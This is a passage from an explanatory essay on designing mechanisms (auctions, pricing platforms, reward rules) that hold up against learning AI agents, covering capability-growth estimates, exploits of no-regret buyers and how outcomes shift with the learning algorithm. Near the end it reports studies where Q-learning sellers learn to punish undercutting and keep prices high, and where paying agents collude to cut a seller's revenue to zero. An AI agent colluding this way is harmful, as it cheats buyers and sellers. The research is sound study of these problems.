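A designer also needs to know how soon stronger agents will arrive. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) put the earlier doubling time, from 2019 to 2025, at about seven months.

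By the end of the 18 months that a rule has to last, agents' horizon would be 32 times as long at the faster rate and about 6 times as long at the slower rate.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much progress extra attempts can cover. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work, and consider an exploit that a future agent would find in half of its attempts. Today's exploiter then needs this many independent attempts:

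| Future agent's lead | Time at 3.6 months per doubling | Time at 7 months per doubling | Success per attempt today | Attempts for a 95% chance of finding the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 4 months | 7 months | 25% | 11 |
| 2 doublings | 7 months | 14 months | 6% | 47 |
| 3 doublings | 11 months | 21 months | 0.4% | about 770 |
| 4 doublings | 14 months | 28 months | 0.002% | about 196,000 |
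| 5 doublings | 18 months | 35 months | 0.00000002% | about 13 billion |

On these assumptions, many attempts can substitute for about a year of progress at the faster rate, but very little more. That period would be shorter if the exploiters shared habits, and could be considerably longer if they had access to source code.

The translation into months is very loose. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and finding an exploit may take a different mix of skills. The table also doesn't account for agents' ability to notice and correct their mistakes. The measurements are noisy too. The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that one model's horizon had a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the November rate.

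Progress may also be slower on real work than on benchmarks, as Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. It is also uneven across tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Today's exploiters could likewise be nearly as good as their successors at finding one kind of exploit and years behind them at finding another.

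## When does a mechanism work only because of how its training agents learn?

A rule that holds up in training can fail against agents that are no more capable than the exploiters but learn differently. The clearest demonstration is in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, where Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) prove that a seller can take almost everything an item is worth from a buyer that uses one of several standard learning algorithms. They also construct another algorithm, with the same kind of guarantee, that limits the seller to what an ordinary fixed price would earn.

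### A buyer that only looks back

The seller offers an item in each of T rounds, and the buyer chooses its bids with a no-regret algorithm. An algorithm's regret is how much more it would have earned by repeating the best single bid in every round. A no-regret algorithm keeps regret per round negligible when T is large. Zero regret for a mechanism is a stricter standard because it compares an agent's behaviour with every possible strategy, including those that change partway through.

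Most standard no-regret algorithms are also mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an action that would have earned clearly less so far than another. Let σ_i be the total that action i would have earned so far. If σ_i is more than γT below σ_j for some other action j, a mean-based algorithm chooses i with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds T grows. Multiplicative weights, which the buyers used in the two-label sale described earlier, is one example.

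Suppose the buyer values the item at 1/2 and there are 1,200 rounds. The seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds, then charges 1. The buyer gains 0.5 per round in the first half, for a total of 300. It then loses 0.5 per round, but until the very end buying still has a better overall record than not buying, so it keeps buying until its gains are gone. The seller collects 600, the item's full value to the buyer over the 1,200 rounds. A far-sighted buyer would stop buying when the price rose, keep its 300 and pay nothing.

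Buying in every round earned 0 in total, and so did never buying, so the learner has no regret towards either. It ends up 300 worse off than a buyer that stopped at round 600, but its algorithm doesn't make that comparison. Braverman and colleagues point out that the learner couldn't easily have known when to stop, because the high prices might have been a passing anomaly. If a designer's exploiters were all mean-based learners, they would miss the strategy of stopping at round 600, and the designer would measure a regret of 0 when the true regret was 300.

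The trick gains the seller nothing in this case. A fixed price just under 1/2 would also earn almost 600, and would earn it from a far-sighted buyer too. The real gain comes when the buyer's value varies and the seller can't see it. In the paper's main example, the value is drawn at random each round. On average, it is 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. The best fixed price earns 300 over 1,200 rounds. (Prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all do equally well.) Giving the item away for 600 rounds and then charging 1 earns 400:

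| Buyer's value | Share of rounds | When the learner stops buying | Learner pays | Far-sighted buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | Round 800 | 100 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | Never | 150 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | Never | 150 | At most 150 |
| Total | | | 400 | At most 150 |

The learner keeps a separate record for each value. When its value is 1/4, it gains 0.25 in a free round and loses 0.75 in a paid one, so its early gains offset its losses for 200 rounds after the price rises.

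If the seller adds more bidding options and carefully times when each one turns from cheap to expensive, its revenue can get arbitrarily close to 600, the item's full value to the buyer. The seller needs to know how the buyer learns but not what the item is worth to the buyer, because the same scheme works for every distribution of values.

A somewhat better algorithm defeats all such schemes. When the learner's value was 1/2, it kept buying to the end, even though it had already learned to stop at round 800 when its value was 1/4. Braverman and colleagues construct a no-regret algorithm that also checks how it would have done by acting as if its value were lower. Against this buyer, the seller can't earn noticeably more per round than by charging the best fixed price. The proof draws on truthful auctions, in which a bidder can't gain by reporting a different value, much as this buyer would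 have gained almost nothing per round by acting as if it had one.

The seller can also exploit a mean-based buyer that never bids more than the item is worth to it. In this scheme, a bid of 1/2 always wins and costs 1/2, while a bid of 1/4 costs 1/4 but wins only after round 400. When the item is worth 1, the buyer could save money by switching to the lower bid then. But the higher bid has already earned 0.5 per round for 400 rounds, a lead of 200, and the lower bid closes that lead by only 0.25 per round. Catching up takes all 800 remaining rounds, so the buyer pays 1/2 to the end.

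| Scheme | Revenue from a mean-based buyer | Revenue from a far-sighted buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed price | 300 | 300 |
| Lower bid starts winning after round 400 | 350 (if it never overbids) | 300 |
| Free for 600 rounds, then a price of 1 | 400 | 150 |

The last column assumes that a buyer with nothing to gain or lose buys anyway. A seller that switched from the fixed price to the free-item scheme would gain 100 if it was right about the buyer and lose 150 if it was wrong, so it would need to be more than 60% sure to come out ahead on average. Switching to the falling price would gain less but risk almost nothing.

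Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, extend the full-value result to any number of mean-based buyers. Their auction alternates between ordinary second-price rounds and rounds with large surcharges for the winner. They call it fairly impractical and say it isn't meant to guide practice. But an automated search that trained against multiplicative-weights buyers and maximised revenue would rank the free-item scheme above every fixed price, and nobody could tell from the score alone that the extra revenue depended on the buyers' algorithm.

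### The same auctions with different bidders

The outcome of an ordinary auction can depend on how bidders learn, even though nobody designed it to. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two bidders that both value an item at 1 and use Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of what each bid is worth, usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. In a single auction in their setting, the only equilibrium is for both bidders to make the highest available bid below 1, whether the winner pays its own bid (first-price) or the second-highest bid (second-price). Over a million auctions, bidders settled at this competitive level in the second-price format, but their average bid in the first-price format was only 0.24.

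The difference comes from what happens after one bidder experiments. Suppose both bid 0.2, and then one tries a higher bid and starts winning. The other now loses at 0.2, so it begins trying other bids. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it learns to win by as little as possible, and both bids tend to return to a low level. In a second-price auction, the winner's bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it has no incentive to lower that bid.

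Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made first-price auctions competitive too. With this information, a bidder can update its estimate for every bid, not just the one it made, so it stops favoring low bids that would now lose. Google started giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display-advertising auctions to first-price.

The ranking of the two formats reverses when bidders learn with multiplicative weights, another common algorithm. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) simulated two such bidders, with values of 1 and 0.5, in a second-price auction. The winner should pay 0.5, but it paid about 0.27 on average. Once the higher-value bidder has learned to bid above 0.5, the other bidder loses with any bid from 0 to 0.5. All of those bids earn it the same payoff, zero, so it doesn't learn to favor one, and its bids stay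 scattered across that range. The winner pays the losing bid, so the average price stays below 0.5.

In first-price auctions, the same algorithm approached the competitive price with these values. It also did so, very slowly, when both values were 1, as they were in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations. This fits their finding about feedback, because multiplicative weights uses what every possible bid would have earned.

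A designer who tested only with Q-learners would therefore choose the second-price auction, while one who tested only with multiplicative weights would choose the first-price auction. The second-price result is more surprising because that auction has zero true regret. Truthful bidding is a best response, but the weaker bidder has many others, and its learning can end at any of them. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) analyses a remedy in which the seller occasionally runs a different truthful auction, which gives the weaker bidder some evidence that truthful bidding is profitable. The seller must weigh faster learning against the revenue it may lose in those rounds.

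The low bids in first-price auctions may also be temporary. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that simple Q-learners that keep exploring, but only rarely, spend almost all their time at the equilibrium in the long run, under both first-price and second-price rules. The format changes only how long they take to get there. Even when both bidders explored only the best deviations, the time needed to reach equilibrium rose from a single exploration under second-price rules to more than 10,000 under first-price rules. The increase was far steeper when they could also try bids that were too high, because those experiments undo some of what the bidders have learned. If reaching equilibrium takes longer than the market lasts, the seller may still face low bids throughout.

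*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) varied ten features at once over 1,024 runs with Q-learners that valued the item at 1. Average revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21%, about 28 times the effect of format. The next most important features were how heavily bidders weighted future payoffs and whether they updated one estimate at a time or all of them.

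That average combines opposite effects, however. By Rawat's fitted coefficients, first-price auctions earned about 0.05 more than second-price ones when bidders ignored the future, and about 0.04 less when they weighted it heavily. He also found that bidders that updated all their estimates at once paid slightly less (about 0.03) in first-price auctions, which is hard to reconcile with Banchio and Skrzypacz's result. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) also notes that the original finding came from specific implementations of symmetric Q-learners.

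Rawat then repeated the comparison with other kinds of bidders. LinUCB and Thompson sampling learn which bid works best for each private signal a bidder receives. Pacing algorithms, which are closer to what large advertising platforms use, raise or lower bids so that a fixed budget lasts.

| Bidders | First-price revenue compared with second-price |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant values | +0.8% |
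| Q-learning, varying values | −11.0% |
| LinUCB | −19.0% |
| Thompson sampling | −8.7% |
| Pacing with multiplicative updates | +9.0% |
| Pacing with a feedback controller | +28.7% |

The pacing bidders also had budgets and a different distribution of values, so the algorithm alone may not explain the reversal. Either way, advice about auction formats from experiments with Q-learners can be wrong for bidders that manage budgets.

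### Two display rules with the same stable prices

Learning dynamics can also help a designer reach a good outcome that is already stable. In the pricing-platform experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, two Q-learning sellers post prices between 1.0 and 2.1, and the platform decides which of them to show to shoppers. Showing both gives shoppers more choice, but hiding expensive sellers, who then sell nothing, pushes prices down. Each unit costs the sellers either 1.0 or 1.5, with equal probability, and the platform can't see which. The platform aims to maximise consumer surplus, which is what shoppers gain from the products beyond what they pay. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) posed an earlier version of the problem, also with Q-learning sellers.

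The researchers trained 25 display rules and compared them with two simple ones. The fixed cap shows every seller that charges at most 1.55. The two-threshold rule shows every seller that charges at most about 1.31. Above that, up to 1.55, it shows only the cheaper seller, or both if they tie.

| Display rule | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Best of 10,000 random rules | 0.464 |
| Fixed cap | 0.643 |
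| Learned rules, mean | 0.697 |
| Two-threshold rule | 0.736 |
| Learned rules, median | 0.743 |
| Best learned rule | 0.755 |

The learned rules beat the fixed cap by 8.4% on average, but five of them did worse than the cap. Those five lowered the mean below the score of the two-threshold rule, which a person could state in one sentence.

The best learned rule's small advantage over the two-threshold rule comes entirely from how the sellers learn. When costs are high, sellers settle at 1.55 under both rules. When costs are low, the good outcome is for both sellers to charge about 1.31. They reached it in all 25 fresh runs under the learned rule and in 20 of 25 under the two-threshold rule. In the other five runs, they got stuck at 1.47 or 1.55.

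Yet a price of 1.31 is equally stable under both rules. A seller that cuts its price by one step sells more, but its profit falls from 0.152 to 0.133, and a seller that charges more is no longer shown to buyers. Under the two-threshold rule, no other pair of fixed prices is stable in this way when costs are low. A designer who looked only for equilibria would have predicted 1.31 and had no reason to prefer the learned rule.

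The rules treat sellers identically whenever their prices are equal, but differ in 70 of the 210 combinations of unequal prices. Settled sellers rarely visit these combinations, but sellers still exploring often do, and the profits they earn there determine which prices they try again.

For example, suppose two sellers can each charge a high or a low price. Each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. A seller that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 4 under rule X and 3.1 under rule Y, and the rival earns nothing. Both charging the low price is the only equilibrium under either rule. But sellers have to discover that undercutting is profitable, and their profits also vary with whatever the rival happens to try. Undercutting gains a seller 1 under X and only 0.1 under Y. Distinguishing a gain a tenth as large from random variation takes about a hundred times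 as many trials, so sellers under Y could charge the high price for a very long time. Xu and Zhao found a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, where Q-learners took much longer to reach mutual defection as the gain from defecting shrank.

The evidence for the learned rule's advantage is decent but not overwhelming. If the two rules were equally reliable, a split as uneven as 25 to 20 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Six of the 25 learned rules tied for the top score, which makes luck less likely. However, every run used the same Q-learning algorithm with a new random seed, so the 25 successes show only that the rule doesn't depend on lucky seeds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether its advantage would persist with other learners. If it didn't, the platform would probably still be much better off than the seller with the free-item scheme, because sellers that reached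 the good price would have no immediate reason to leave it.

### Swapping the learner

A designer can test for this kind of dependence by freezing the finished mechanism, training new agents that learn in a different way, and checking whether the outcome survives. The cases so far suggest what to change:

| Change | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | Replacing Q-learning with multiplicative weights reverses the ranking of first- and second-price auctions. |
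| Starting point | Q-learners that don't explore can stay at any shared price for ever, depending on their initial estimates. |
| Exploration | A long opening phase of random bids leads no-regret bidders in second-price auctions to bid truthfully. |
| Memory | A buyer that judges by only the last 120 rounds pays the free-item seller 60 instead of 600. |
| Foresight | A far-sighted buyer cuts the free-item seller's revenue from 400 to at most 150. |

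The memory figure is for a buyer that always values the item at 1/2. Sixty rounds after the price rises, the buyer remembers as many free rounds as expensive ones, so buying no longer looks better than not buying.

More memory can also make an outcome worse for the designer. Xu and Zhao's proof that prices become competitive in the long run covers only Q-learners that don't condition their actions on the past. They cite a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learners that could see past prices learned to punish rivals for undercutting, and so kept prices high.

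An agent's foresight matters most when the designer keeps adjusting the rule. Many sellers use past bids to set a minimum price for later auctions. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) explains that a patient bidder can then gain by bidding untruthfully, even if truthful bidding is best in each auction on its own. The bidder accepts a worse result in earlier auctions to influence the minimum price in later ones. A search whose agents maximise only their immediate payoff would never find this exploit.

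Changing one property at a time can miss problems that appear only in combination, just as the effect of auction format in Rawat's runs depended on how much bidders cared about the future. Two settings for each of the five properties make 32 combinations. For the display rule, testing each combination 25 times at each of the two cost levels would add 1,600 runs of seller learning to the search, about 8% of the 20,000 that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used to train one rule. Rawat recommends a factorial design of this kind for any pairing of bidding algorithm and auction, although his experiments include no deep reinforcement learning or language-model bidders.

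If the outcome changes, the new agents may just be bad at learning, so the designer should also compare what the old and new agents earn. In the free-item scheme with varying values, the mean-based buyer gains 150 and the far-sighted buyer gains 300, so buyers have a strong reason to switch, and the seller should expect to lose its extra revenue. If the new agents had earned less than the old ones, few people would use them, and the failure would be less worrying.

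### When the designer knows the learners

A good reply to all this is that a designer who knows which learners will face the mechanism is justified in designing for them. If the sellers on a platform use Q-learning, the learned display rule is better than the two-threshold rule, and insisting on equilibrium analysis would leave shoppers paying high prices in some markets for no benefit. Designers often know which learners to expect because they supply them. Kolumbus and Nisan note that an advertising platform often provides the agent that bids on an advertiser's behalf. The reply is even stronger for a reward function, since the developer who writes it usually also chooses the training algorithm.

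The safest way to use such knowledge is to lead agents to an outcome they have no reason to leave. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe a 2024 result by B. H. Zhang and colleagues, in which an outside mediator steers no-regret learners to an equilibrium of its choice. The mediator has to know the players' payoffs and pay them along the way, but its average payment per round shrinks towards zero. The method needs only the no-regret property, which many algorithms share. By contrast, the free-item scheme relies on a narrower property and keeps buyers at an outcome they would be better off leaving.

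Designers can also easily overestimate how much they know about the learners. A study of advertising auctions on Bing, which partly motivated Braverman and colleagues, found that most bidders behaved consistently with no-regret learning. But as Cai and colleagues point out, the study did not identify which algorithms the bidders used. The buyer that defeats the free-item scheme is also a no-regret learner.

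Even a designer who supplies the agents can't control what users tell them. In Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price auction, if a user values the item at 0.4 and reports that value to its agent, the agent loses almost every time to a rival who values the item at 0.5. If the user reports 1 instead, the agent wins almost every time and pays about 0.27, so the user gains 0.13 per auction. The user benefits from lying to its own agent, even though lying to the auctioneer brings no benefit. A companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), concludes that a designer has to analyse the game between the users as well as the one between their agents.

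Users could also let their agents pay one another. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) finds that this gives regret-minimising bidders in a second-price auction an incentive to collude, and that simple payments can reduce the seller's revenue to zero.
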